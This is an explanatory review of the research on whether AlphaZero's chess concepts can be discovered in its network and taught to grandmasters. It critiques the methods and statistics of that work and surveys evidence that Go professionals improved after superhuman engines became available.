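Layers 20 and 21 belong to the branch that outputs the value, and layer 23 to the one that outputs the move probabilities. AlphaZero's games have a higher rank than human games, by about 5% in layer 19 and 3% in layer 23. The researchers treat rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts, and conclude that AlphaZero's games encode features that human games do not. They therefore looked for new concepts in layers 19 and 23.

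A layer's rank is a poor measure of how many concepts it represents. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) explains the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. If so, a layer with 16,384 activations could represent far more than 16,384 concepts, although its rank cannot exceed 16,384. A single concept could also add several directions to the rank if the network represents it differently in different positions.

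The extra directions may also come from different kinds of position rather than new ideas. Schut and colleagues consider this possibility and point out that the input rank is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games than for human ones. But the input rank could hardly have revealed a difference, because both ranks are close to 736, the number of possible pairings of a piece and a square (each kind and colour of piece can stand on 64 squares, or 48 for pawns). Two collections of games can each contain nearly every piece on nearly every square and still differ greatly in which combinations of pieces appear, and the later layers respond to those combinations.

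Both sets of positions also went through AlphaZero's network, which had trained on positions from its own games. The rank may be higher for AlphaZero's games only because the network distinguishes more finely between positions of the kind it trained on. A concept that only people have might not appear in the network's activations, however often grandmasters used it. A higher rank also doesn't show that AlphaZero's directions include all the human ones, since each set of games could produce directions that the other lacks.

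The comparison therefore supports the narrower claim that AlphaZero's network responds in somewhat more varied ways to its own games than to grandmasters' games. Comparing positions with similar openings, material and game length would give better evidence, as would repeating the comparison in a network trained on human games. Comparing two samples of human games would show how much rank varies by chance.

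### The novelty filter

Rank describes whole collections of games, so the researchers needed another measure to judge individual concepts. They used singular value decomposition, which turns the activations from a set of games into a list of patterns. The patterns are at right angles to one another, and the ones that account for most of the activations come first. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept vector *w* as a weighted sum of *k* patterns from human games, h₁ to hₖ, and again from *k* patterns from AlphaZero's games, a₁ to aₖ:

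novelty = min‖w − Σβh‖² − min‖w − Σγa‖²

Each minimum is the error left by the best choice of weights *β* or *γ*. The score is positive if AlphaZero's patterns rebuild the vector more accurately. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of *k* they tried.

Suppose the concept vector is (0, 1), the main human pattern is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's main pattern is (0.6, 0.8). The human pattern can't rebuild any of the vector, so its error is 1. AlphaZero's pattern reduces the error to 0.36, so the novelty score is 0.64. If each side had a second pattern at right angles to its first, both could rebuild the vector perfectly and the score would be 0. A direction can therefore have a positive score when it is present in human games but more prominent in AlphaZero's.

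This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test. Out of 10,000 initial candidates, 240 would pass the teachability test and about 175 would also pass this filter.

Passing the novelty filter is weak evidence that a concept is new to people. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so one would expect patterns from those games to represent them better than patterns from human games. An idea that grandmasters know well but rarely have occasion to use could also pass. The preprint does not report how many vectors from human games would pass the same test, a figure that would help in interpreting the result. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that novelty in chess is partly subjective, since almost any complex idea is related to some familiar one. Grandmasters later judged some of the surviving concepts.

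### What kinds of concept can the method miss?

The method assumes that a concept is a direction in the network's activations, meaning that a weighted sum of them is higher when more of the concept is present. Probes have found many human concepts this way, but some concepts do not fit. Suppose one activation is 1 when White's bishop is on light squares and 0 when it is on dark squares, and another does the same for Black's bishop. Players care whether the two bishops are on opposite colours, which is true for (1, 0) and (0, 1). A weighted sum that scores both of these above (0, 0) needs two positive weights, so it scores (1, 1) highest, even though the bishops are then on the same colour. The method could find this concept only if the network had combined the two facts into another activation. Schut and colleagues accept that they may have missed concepts like this.

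They also look for a single concept behind each plan, although a plan may have several purposes. A vector that separates two lines of play could combine better piece placement, a restriction on the opponent and a tactical threat. Their description of one discovered concept includes all three, and they admit that it is not obvious what its prototypes have in common. AlphaZero may have a single idea that people can describe only in parts, or the vector may combine several ideas.

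The inequalities must hold at every step, so they exclude another group of concepts. For example, a player who sacrifices a piece to win a queen three moves later is behind in material until then, so a vector for material would fail the inequalities even though the purpose of the plan was to win material.

Even a vector that represents one concept comes without an explanation. To relate the new concepts to familiar ones, the researchers measured how strongly each concept was present in sample positions and used regression to predict its strength from that of the others. They linked two concepts if one helped to predict the other at the 5% level of statistical significance. One new concept had strong links to space and to recapturing pieces. In another test, students taught one concept improved more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones, so the links carry some information. But 29% of all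 possible links among 791 concepts met the standard, which is too many to give a short description of any one concept.

### Sparse autoencoders and other methods

Sparse autoencoders, which are now common in research on language models, also find directions without labels. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce a layer's activations *x* as a weighted sum of learned directions:

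x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each direction *d* is called a feature, and *f* is the amount of it present in a given position. Training penalises both errors in the reconstruction and the total amount of features used, so only a few are active at a time. *Position* (2025), which recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknowns, explains that sparsity is used because a dataset may contain many concepts, but a single example usually contains only a few.

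An autoencoder learns thousands of directions from many positions, whereas Schut and colleagues fit each vector to a particular choice between lines. The autoencoder is therefore better suited to finding features that recur. But a recurring feature may not affect the program's choice of move or be new to people, so it would still have to pass tests of teachability and novelty. *Position* also defines concepts by descriptions in ordinary language, which would exclude any chess idea that nobody can yet describe.

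Board games are convenient for testing autoencoders because researchers can calculate the true state of the board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) describes several kinds of autoencoder trained on chess and Othello networks, using a layer where probes could already read many facts about the board. These experiments are a good test of whether a method recovers known facts, but they do not show whether it would find an unknown idea.

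*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) is the attempt closest to the AlphaZero study. Poupart used Leela and, like Schut and colleagues, compared positions from preferred and rejected lines. The autoencoder had two groups of features, one trained to represent what the two lines shared and the other to represent how they differed.

The separation largely failed. Poupart trained a classifier to tell from the features whether a position came from a preferred or a rejected line. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive answers that were right with the share of true cases it found, was 0.57 with the features meant to capture differences and 0.54 with the shared ones. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if the two kinds of position were equally common. The example features, which Poupart picked by hand, seem to concern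 piece safety and rook threats, both familiar ideas.

Lin and colleagues reported stronger results in 2026. Three chess players, rated from about 1000 to above 2100, scored each feature of a newer Leela network from 1 to 5 for how consistently it responded to the same kind of thing. Features learned from the network's ordinary layers averaged 4.15, and those from its attention layers, which move information between squares, averaged 3.73. The network's own units averaged 2.05. If AlphaZero's individual activations are equally hard to interpret, a vector that uses as few of them as possible may not be the simplest description of a concept, and one that uses few learned features might be better.

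This approach also tends to find what people already know. Lin and colleagues trained their components on 12.5 million positions (800 million squares) from human games on the website Lichess. A feature that matters only in positions people rarely reach would have had little chance to appear. The team also checked a selection of features against rules written by people. One feature marks the destination square of the network's top-ranked move, and 99.2% of the squares where it was active fitted that rule. A feature without a name cannot be checked this way until someone has worked out a rule for it.

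*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an autoencoder for a program that plays a simpler game, in which players sort shapes into buckets. Its features have to reproduce the activations and predict the program's choice of action. The second requirement ties them to decisions, much as the use of preferred lines does in the AlphaZero study. But the researchers evaluate the features by how well they match human-defined concepts, such as the chosen shape or bucket, so this test also favours concepts people can already name.

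*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) uses a different method for Go. It divides the evaluation of a position by KataGo, a free engine that has beaten top human players, into contributions from groups of stones. The joint contribution of two stones is the position's value with both on the board, minus the value with each one alone, plus the value with neither. If two stones are worth 0.10 and 0.05 separately but 0.30 together, and the position is worth 0 without them, their joint contribution is 0.15. Ten stones form 1,024 possible groups, counting the empty one, but only a small share of groups had a noticeable effect on KataGo's evaluation.

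Most of the important groups the researchers found contained many stones, so a short list of them would be less useful to a Go player than a list of small groups. A player can learn what two adjacent stones do for each other and apply it in the next game, but a large group is unlikely to appear again in exactly the same arrangement.

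## Did grandmasters learn AlphaZero's concepts?

Four of the world's best chess players solved 25% of a set of AlphaZero's puzzles. After studying the program's solutions, they solved 47% of a new set. Schut and colleagues take this as a proof of concept that people can learn ideas previously found only in machines. The players may well have learned something, but the study had no control group. They could have learned AlphaZero's concepts or just become more willing to consider unusual moves.

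### Participants and procedure

The preprint by Schut and colleagues names the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion; Hou Yifan, a former women's world champion; Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, a former world champion at blitz, a fast form of chess; and Dommaraju Gukesh, who became world champion in December 2024, after the preprint appeared. Kramnik already knew AlphaZero's style from working with DeepMind on earlier studies of it. The results identify the players only by number, so nobody outside the team can tell whether that familiarity affected his score.

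Each puzzle was a prototype of a concept that had passed the tests for teachability and novelty. Three grandmasters worked on three concepts each, and the other worked on four. No two players shared a concept, so the study covered 13.

In the first phase, each player tried to solve four puzzles for each concept, giving a move and a written summary of their thinking. In the second phase, they went through the same puzzles with the lines that AlphaZero's search preferred. In the third phase, they tried to solve four new puzzles for each concept. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random, so neither set should have been harder except by chance.

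The researchers did not describe the concepts to the players or tell them which puzzles belonged together. They wanted to avoid the errors that a written explanation might introduce, and chess coaches also teach with sets of puzzles on a theme. But the players had to work out each concept from four examples mixed with examples of two or three others. Schut and colleagues say that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, which counts the first set twice. Three of the players saw 24 different puzzles, and the fourth saw 31.

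An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, but according to the preprint, the researchers marked it wrong if the player had found the move for the wrong reason. This rule excludes lucky guesses, but it means that someone had to judge the players' reasoning. By the third phase, the players had seen AlphaZero's plans, so they may have been better at giving reasons that would count.

### The scores

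| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The published table gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, which would be correct if the second set had contained 16 puzzles instead of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

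The first grandmaster accounts for five of the 11 additional correct answers. The other three together went from 13 of 40 correct to 19 of 39, or from 33% to 49%. A player who scores zero is likely to do better next time even without a lesson, because such a low score is usually partly bad luck. The researchers did not choose players for their low scores, so this does not bias the overall result, but it is a reason not to read much into the differences between the four.

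### A bishop's detour

AlphaZero's solution to one of the first-phase puzzles was 9.Bg5, which means that White puts a bishop on g5 on the ninth move. Chess players name a square by its column, a to h from White's left, and its row, 1 to 8 from White's side. The grandmaster who tried the puzzle put the bishop on e3 instead, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre.

Moving the bishop to g5 invites Black to chase it away by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then goes to e3 after all. White loses no time, because Black has used a move to advance the pawn. The position is the same as if the grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to e3, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

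The difference matters in one of the lines AlphaZero calculated. Black castles, which puts the king behind the pawns on that side. The players exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black then moves a knight, which opens a diagonal for a black bishop to attack the queen. White ignores the threat and captures the knight with a pawn. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes Black's bishop.

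Players usually count a queen as nine points and a knight or bishop as three. White has given up the queen for a knight, a bishop and the pawn captured just before. This is normally a bad trade, but White's bishop now has a clear diagonal to the squares beside Black's king, and the pawn on h6 has weakened the king's defences. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better here but would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

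Every strong player knows about provoking a weakness and has seen queen sacrifices. But it is unusual to provoke this weakness four moves before a sacrifice that depends on it, and to give up the queen for a long-term advantage rather than immediate checkmate.

Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2. Five moves later, in one of AlphaZero's lines, White sacrifices a pawn near its own king to gain space and open the position. Players normally avoid such a sacrifice because it exposes the king. The grandmaster missed the ideas in both puzzles. For this concept, the grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles in the first phase and two of four in the third.

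### A retreat from the attack

Another prototype is the position described earlier in which AlphaZero withdraws its queen instead of continuing the attack with a rook capture. The solution is 37.Qc1.

Schut and colleagues report that this plan is the only one that keeps White's advantage. The retreat looks wrong because it relieves the pressure on Black's king, and the plan is slow, so Black has time to prepare for it. Grandmasters know that they can switch an attack from one side to the other, but to find 37.Qc1 they have to recognise that this is the moment to do so, while a promising attack is still under way.

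If these puzzles share a single lesson, it is probably to give less weight to familiar principles in certain positions. Schut and colleagues similarly suggest that people learn strong expectations about which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero places less importance on material and switches more quickly between the two sides of the board. A player would still need to recognize the positions where this lesson applies, and the short descriptions of the concepts don't identify them.

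### The concept that a grandmaster did not learn

The preprint by Schut and colleagues also gives an example of a concept that a grandmaster did not learn. Two of the concept's solutions are 33.g4 and 18.a4. Both are pawn advances by White, but on opposite sides of the board and at different stages of the game. Someone who saw only the moves would have no reason to group them together. The grandmaster saw the full lines but was not told that they belonged to the same concept, and still had to work out what they had in common.

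Schut and colleagues mention differences in puzzle difficulty, concepts that are hard to teach, and overthinking by the players as possible causes of a failure like this. The vector may also not have represented a single idea. Chance is another possible cause, because each set had only four puzzles, and a player who had learned nothing could easily solve one in the first set and none in the second. The score increases on eight concepts could also be due to chance.

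### What the grandmasters thought

The players mostly liked AlphaZero's ideas, calling them "clever" and "very interesting", and one mentioned "something new". A grandmaster wrote that the queen move in the 21.Qd2 puzzle was useful because it protected a pawn and stopped an enemy knight from reaching a good square, but that the later pawn sacrifice was "not natural". In another comment, a player called a position very complicated and wrote that it was not easy to understand what to do.

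The grandmasters' comments are the best available evidence that the ideas were new to people, because grandmasters know almost everything other players know. They are better evidence than the novelty filter, which compared patterns in AlphaZero's network. But the grandmasters knew the solutions were AlphaZero's, and a grandmaster is likely to look for merit in a strange move if AlphaZero recommends it. In a fairer test of novelty, the players would judge a mix of AlphaZero's ideas and rare ideas from human games without knowing which were which.

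The comments are weaker evidence of learning. The remark about the queen move explains what the move does in that position, but a player can understand a solution and still not find a similar one in a later game.

### How strong is the statistical evidence?

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which they call statistically significant. The standard error estimates how much the average would vary by chance if they repeated the study. The average is correct, since 11 additional answers divided by 13 concepts is 0.85. The standard error looks too small compared with a separate calculation from the published counts.

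Scores fell on two concepts, by at least one puzzle each. For the total to rise by 11, the gains on the other eight must add up to at least 13. The most even way to divide 13 among eight concepts is five gains of two puzzles and three gains of one. Any other division would make the changes more varied and the standard error larger. In this most favourable case

sum of squared changes = (5 × 4) + (3 × 1) + (2 × 1) = 25

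variance = (25 − 11²/13) / 12 ≈ 1.31

standard error = √(1.31/13) ≈ 0.32

The true figure should therefore be at least 0.32, almost three times the reported one. The article's main text does not explain how the team calculated 0.12. The two numbers may be in different units. If 0.12 is a fraction of the four puzzles in each set, it equals 0.48 puzzles, which is consistent with the counts.

With a standard error of 0.12, the average gain would be seven standard errors above zero, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. With 0.32, it is 2.7 standard errors above zero, which would still pass the usual 5% significance test. If the gains were somewhat less even, the standard error would rise to about 0.39 and the result would no longer pass.

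A sign test ignores the size of the changes and counts only their direction. Leaving out the three concepts that did not change, eight rose and two fell. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur with a probability of

2 × (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.11

This result is not significant at the 5% level. The test discards information, so it can miss a real effect, but the result also shows that 13 concepts can't establish much.

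The results look more favourable when all 103 answers are pooled. If the answers were independent, the gain of 22 percentage points would have a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 40 points. But answers from the same player, or about the same concept, are likely to be similar, so the real interval is probably wider. The data favour some improvement but give only a very rough estimate of its size. Schut and colleagues describe the study as small and say that firm statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

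### Did they learn concepts or a habit?

Even if the improvement were certain, learning AlphaZero's concepts would not be the only possible explanation. In the second phase, the players saw AlphaZero's solutions and found that most of their own answers had been wrong and that the program often chose a quiet or strange-looking move. They may therefore have learned to distrust obvious moves by the third phase.

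This habit alone could raise a score considerably. Suppose a player narrows each puzzle down to three moves, one natural and two unusual, and AlphaZero's choice is always among them. If the natural move is right in 25% of the puzzles, a player who always chooses it scores 25%, while one who always picks at random between the other two scores 37.5% on average. That difference of 12.5 percentage points is more than half of the gain in the study, and the player has learned no concept. The habit would be useless in an ordinary game, where the natural move is usually good.

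Schut and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call priming. They argue that top players routinely look for ideas that are not obvious, so a few puzzles should affect them less than they would affect weaker players. They also say the extent of the effect is unclear.

The reply is reasonable about general alertness, since a former world champion already knows to look for sacrifices. But the players also learned what kind of puzzle the researchers had chosen, which their chess experience couldn't have told them. Some of the benefit may not have been specific to the concept, as with the weaker version of AlphaZero, which also improved on random positions. The grandmaster study had no random positions in its final test, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was specific to the concept.

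A chess blogger raises a different doubt in *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the website Lichess. The blogger suggests that grandmasters often know the concept but miss a critical move in the calculation or struggle to choose between competing ideas. In the 9.Bg5 puzzle, a grandmaster could have thought of provoking the pawn but rejected the idea because the queen sacrifice was too hard to foresee. The blogger also gives a simpler argument for the bishop's detour, which is that advancing another pawn to f5, one of Black's standard plans, is less effective with the pawn on h6.

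This is a good explanation of why the players missed so many puzzles at first, but not of why they did better later, because their ability to calculate can hardly have improved much after a few dozen puzzles. They may have learned which moves deserve calculation, which would be real learning even if they already knew every idea involved. They may also have worked harder on the second set.

The scoring also measured agreement with AlphaZero, which is not the same as playing better. The rule for choosing positions required AlphaZero's line to be clearly better than at least one rejected line, but a third move might have been almost as good, and a player who chose it would have received no credit. AlphaZero's best move may also be a poor one for a person. Someone who plays 9.Bg5 without seeing the queen sacrifice gains less from it than AlphaZero would, and 37.Qc1 begins a long regrouping that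 a person could easily mishandle.

### What would a controlled study look like?

No one appears to have published a replication as of October 2026. Schut and colleagues describe their work as a preliminary study on their research group's website. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that Schut and colleagues used only standard chess positions. It studies another network's concepts using Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, but does not study what people learn. Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles they gave to the grandmasters, so other researchers could reuse them. They withheld the individual answers to protect the players' privacy, so nobody else can reanalyse the original results in detail.

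A better study would randomly assign players to two groups. One group would study puzzles that share a concept, and the other would study equally hard but unrelated puzzles, both with AlphaZero's solutions. Both groups would then take the same test on new puzzles for the concept. Because they would have had the same practice and exposure to odd moves, a difference between their scores would be evidence that the concept itself had helped. The researchers could first try the puzzles on other strong players to check that the two sets are equally hard.

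A third group could study the concept's puzzles without any solutions, because grandmasters are very good at teaching themselves and might gain as much from an hour alone with the puzzles as from AlphaZero's lines. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains why this comparison matters, using a standard set by the computer scientist Donald Michie. A machine achieves "ultra-strong" learning if what it communicates improves people's performance more than studying the examples on their own would. In a 2018 experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, people could not reliably work out a rule from examples, but could apply it to new cases after reading the definition a program had learned. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar comparison in which one group taught itself and two others received explanations.

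Other experiments offer useful details:

- *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes lessons on two common chess tactics, forks and pins. Some learners received useful explanations of the recommended moves, some received none, and some received placebo explanations. A placebo group can show whether an explanation helps because of its content or only because people like to receive one.
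- In *StudentBench* (2026), a comparison of AI and human tutors, students took a test, had an hour of teaching and took another test with different questions. The tutors saw each student's earlier mistakes but never the questions in the final test, so they could not coach students on the answers.
- *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) compares chains of human learners that began with AI players and chains that did not. The second kind shows what people discover without a machine's help.

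The final test should also include positions where the natural move is correct. A player who had only picked up a habit of choosing strange moves would do worse on these, while one who had learned when the concept applies would not. The people who judge the players' reasoning should not know which group an answer came from, or whether the player gave it before or after the lesson.

A further test could separate knowing a concept from calculating well. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes to test how well someone understands a machine's concept by asking them to predict its value for new examples, including chess positions. A grandmaster could look at two lines of play and say which one scores higher on the concept vector. The player would not have to find either line, so missing a sacrifice would not affect the answer. Accurate predictions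 would still not show whether the concept helps the player in a game.

Finally, the players should take another test a few weeks or months later. A habit picked up from one batch of puzzles is likely to fade, and a player preparing for tournaments needs knowledge that lasts.

### How many players would it take?

Suppose that the concept group scores 47% in the final test and the control group scores 25%, the same figures as after and before the lessons in the original study. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% level, each group needs about

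(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.47 × 0.53) / (0.47 − 0.25)² ≈ 71

answers. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The original study had 52 answers before the lessons and 51 after, so it was too small to detect even this large a difference reliably.

The formula assumes that all the answers are independent. If each player gives *m* answers, and two answers by the same player have a correlation of *ρ*, the required number grows by a factor of

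1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 12 answers per player and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.1, so each group needs about 150 answers, or 13 players. Allowing for similarities between puzzles on the same concept would raise the number further.

The control group would probably improve too. If practice and priming alone raised its score to 36%, only half of the original gain could be due to learning the concept. Detecting this smaller difference would take about 310 answers in each group even if all the answers were independent, and about 54 players in each group with the same correlation as before. Few people play at the level of the original four, so a study of this size would have to include weaker grandmasters.

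Each player could instead act as their own control. The researchers would choose six concepts, teach the player three of them at random, and test the player on all six. Priming should raise scores on all six, while learning the concepts should raise scores only on the three taught. Differences in ability between players would not affect this comparison, so the study would need fewer players. But a lesson on one concept may also help with another, as it did for the weaker version of AlphaZero, and the comparison would then underestimate what the player had learned.

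Larger samples are easy to find among ordinary players. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a year of records from 3.1 million active Chess.com users, who attempted an average of 490 puzzles each. These records alone cannot show which puzzles cause improvement, because the site chose easier ones for players who kept failing, and people who practise a lot may improve for other reasons. But a site of this size could assign lessons at random, which would test whether prototypes are a good way to teach, though not whether the ideas are new to the best players.

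### From puzzles to games

Solving puzzles matters to a player only if it leads to better results. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) describes a way to measure results directly. The researchers compared moves recommended by a model of human play, by Stockfish, and by a method meant to account for how a person would continue. They gave each participant 30 positions in which the recommended move had already been made. The participant then played out the game against a program that imitated human players, with three minutes for all their own moves plus two seconds per move.

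That experiment tested which moves are useful to people. The same setup could test learning if the players had to find the move themselves. A grandmaster who had studied the bishop's detour would play out a similar position against an opponent of equal strength, and would be scored on the result of the game, whether or not the moves matched AlphaZero's. This would give credit for good alternatives and show whether the player could handle the positions that followed.

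Ordinary tournament games would be the most realistic test, but also the least sensitive. A concept may be relevant in only a few games out of a hundred, so its effect on a player's rating would be small. A gain of 10 rating points, for example, raises the expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to 51.4%. If half of the games are draws, an 80% chance of detecting that difference between two groups would require about 9,500 games in each.

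## Have Go players improved by learning from programs?

Professional Go has the thousands of tournament games needed to detect a small improvement in play. Archives hold every move of the major games from several decades, and players gained access to superhuman programs at a known time. In February 2017, eleven months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a new version of the free engine Leela became the first public program stronger than any person. Leela Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaGo Zero's method, appeared that October. Professionals are not allowed to use a program during a game, so any improvement in their moves has to come from what they learned beforehand.

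Go players' moves improved, at least by the engines' scoring, and most clearly in the opening. It is less certain how much of what they learned the players understood.

### Scoring 5.8 million moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each position they had KataGo choose a move, then compared the probability of winning after KataGo's move with the probability after the player's. This took 10,000 simulated game patterns per move, or 58 billion in all. The quality of a move, in percentage points, is

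quality = 100 − (win probability after KataGo's move − win probability after the player's move)

If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's move 52%, the quality is 97. The score compares the player's move with KataGo's in the same position, so a player who is losing badly can still score 100.

The average quality of players' moves changed little between 1950 and 2016, which surprised the researchers, but then rose sharply. Most moves were about 0.60 points better after superhuman programs arrived, adjusting for the player and how far the game had gone.

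A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.60 percentage points per move adds up to about 18 points. Against an opponent who had not improved, that would raise the chance of winning an even position to 68%. But professionals mostly play one another, so their gains largely cancel out. Elo ratings can't measure this shared progress either, because they compare players only with each other and don't change if everyone improves equally.

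### Who improved most?

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, used Leela Zero to score the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. Before Leela's release, the players' average move left them with a winning probability 2.47 percentage points lower than the engine's choice. After the release, this gap shrank by 0.756 points, or almost a third. The improvement grew gradually, from about 0.2 points in the spring of 2017 to about 1.3 by the end of 2019. Moves that lowered a player's winning probability by 10 points or more became 34% less frequent.

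Nobody recorded how much each professional used a program, so Choi and colleagues compared groups that probably differed in their use. Players under 27 when Leela appeared improved more than older players, by 0.20 to 0.27 points per move. Players from China and South Korea improved more than players from Japan, which had hosted no AlphaGo match and where people rarely searched for it on Google. Every group had some access to programs, so these differences probably understate the benefit of using them. The groups also differ in other ways. For example, a teenager usually improves faster than a 45-year-old even without a program. However, the two age groups had followed similar trends before Leela's release.

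Roughly two thirds of the younger players' extra gain over the first 180 moves came in the first 30. The extra gain averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over all 180. Each player makes half of the moves, so the totals are about 3.0 points over 15 moves and 4.5 points over 90.

### Scoring players with the engine they trained on

Choi and colleagues scored the moves with Leela Zero, which the South Korean national team had been using for training, so higher scores may partly reflect agreement with the engine rather than better play. Suppose two opening moves are equally good, but the engine gives one a winning probability of 52% and the other 50%. If professionals switch to the first because they have seen the engine's numbers, their score for that move rises by two percentage points while their play is no better. Engines can rate one of two equally good moves higher,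 as AlphaZero's separate training runs did in the Ruy Lopez. The average gain in Go is less than one percentage point per move, so even small errors in the engine's evaluations matter.

Leela Zero is far stronger than any professional, so its evaluations must usually be better than theirs, and a quirk in them is unlikely to explain a large fall in 10-point mistakes. Shin and colleagues also found an improvement when they evaluated moves with a different engine, KataGo. But KataGo also learned by self-play, so the two engines may share some mistakes.

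Choi and colleagues also found that players chose Leela Zero's top-ranked move more often. This is good evidence that the players had learned from programs, but it does not show that the moves were better.

Game results provide a check that doesn't require an engine. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015–2016 and 58.5% in 2017–2019. The younger group would probably have won more often even without programs, because Choi and colleagues grouped players by their age in February 2017, and over the period a 15-year-old became a 19-year-old while a 45-year-old became a 49-year-old. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers put the increase at 2.4 percentage points, and they attribute about 19% of that to better play in the first 30 moves.

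That is less than half a point, although the engine's scores imply that younger players gained an extra 3 points in the opening. The attribution is rough, but a plausible reason for the difference is that an engine estimates the chance of winning if both sides continue to play at its own level. People make much larger mistakes later in the game, and these can easily outweigh a small lead from the opening. A real improvement by the engine's measure may therefore be worth much less between two people.

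Researchers could reduce the circularity by rescoring the same games with a later, stronger engine and a much longer search. They could also compare international match results before and after 2017 for countries that took up programs early and countries that took them up late.

### New moves, but fewer openings

To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence found in no earlier game in their archive. If the first nine moves had occurred before but the tenth made the sequence new, the tenth is the novel move. The novelty score is 60 minus the novel move's number, or 50 in this example, so a higher score means the players left known sequences earlier. Novel moves should come later as an archive grows, but they began to come earlier after superhuman programs arrived.

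The researchers then compared the quality of novel moves with that of all others at the same stage of the game. The figures here are in percentage points, relative to the other moves before programs arrived:

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |

Before 2016, moves that left the known sequences were usually worse than familiar ones. Afterwards, these novel moves were only about 0.1 points worse, so they had improved more than familiar moves.

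Novelty had only a small direct role in the improvement according to these figures, although the article's title suggests that it was a major cause. A game has only one novel move by this definition. If that move improved by 1.11 points and the other 59 by 0.60 each, the novel move accounts for about 3% of the total gain. Novelty could also have helped indirectly, if players who gave up an old opening reached positions that they could play more accurately. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the increase in novelty caused the increase in quality.

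As players moved away from the old sequences, their play also became more alike. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied standard corner patterns in 52,507 professional games from 2003 to 2021. Players have refined these patterns, called *joseki*, over centuries to give both sides an equal result. The researchers defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in the corner where play begins. The most common pattern after Leela's release had hardly ever occurred before it, and its share soon reached 18.7%. The combined share of the four most common patterns had been 8–13% for 15 years, and it rose to 37%.

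The researchers also calculated a concentration index, which is the sum of the squared shares of all the patterns:

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The index rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. If *n* patterns are equally common, the index is 1/*n*, so the change is equivalent to professionals going from about 200 equally common patterns to about 20.

Play can become more novel and less diverse at the same time, because Shin and colleagues compare each game with past games, while the index compares games from the same year. If every professional drops an old pattern for the same new one, play becomes less like the past and more uniform. A game can also be new as a whole even if each corner follows a standard pattern, since ten patterns for each of the four corners allow 10,000 combinations.

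The new corner patterns are the clearest case so far of knowledge passing from M−H, the knowledge only machines have, into M∩H, the knowledge machines and humans share, and it took only a few years. But as the whole profession converges on the engines' patterns, it may adopt some that engines choose partly because of an accident of training, and fewer people will be playing the alternatives that could expose the accident.

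The strongest professionals converged most on the same patterns. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. *The dual edges of AI* attributes this to expertise, because programs don't give reasons for their moves and it takes a strong player to see what a new pattern is for and how to continue after it. Yet in the study of move quality by the same four researchers, the weakest professionals closed up to 49% of their gap to the engine, slightly more than the strongest, who closed up to 45%. The top players may have adopted more of the programs' openings but had fewer mistakes to correct.

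### Did players memorise the moves or understand them?

A modern Go program shows a player several candidate moves, a winning probability for each, and the continuation it expects. In interviews quoted by Choi and colleagues, Shin Jin-seo, who was ranked first in the world in 2020, said he looks at the program's suggestions, uses it to predict what opponents will play early in the game, and learns from the winning probabilities. He said that replaying a game with other players to find the mistakes, as players used to do, had become almost meaningless. Someone who trains this way may work out why a move is good, but could also adopt it only because the program gives it a higher winning probability. Lee Sedol said AlphaGo's play made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right, and he concluded that he had to study more.

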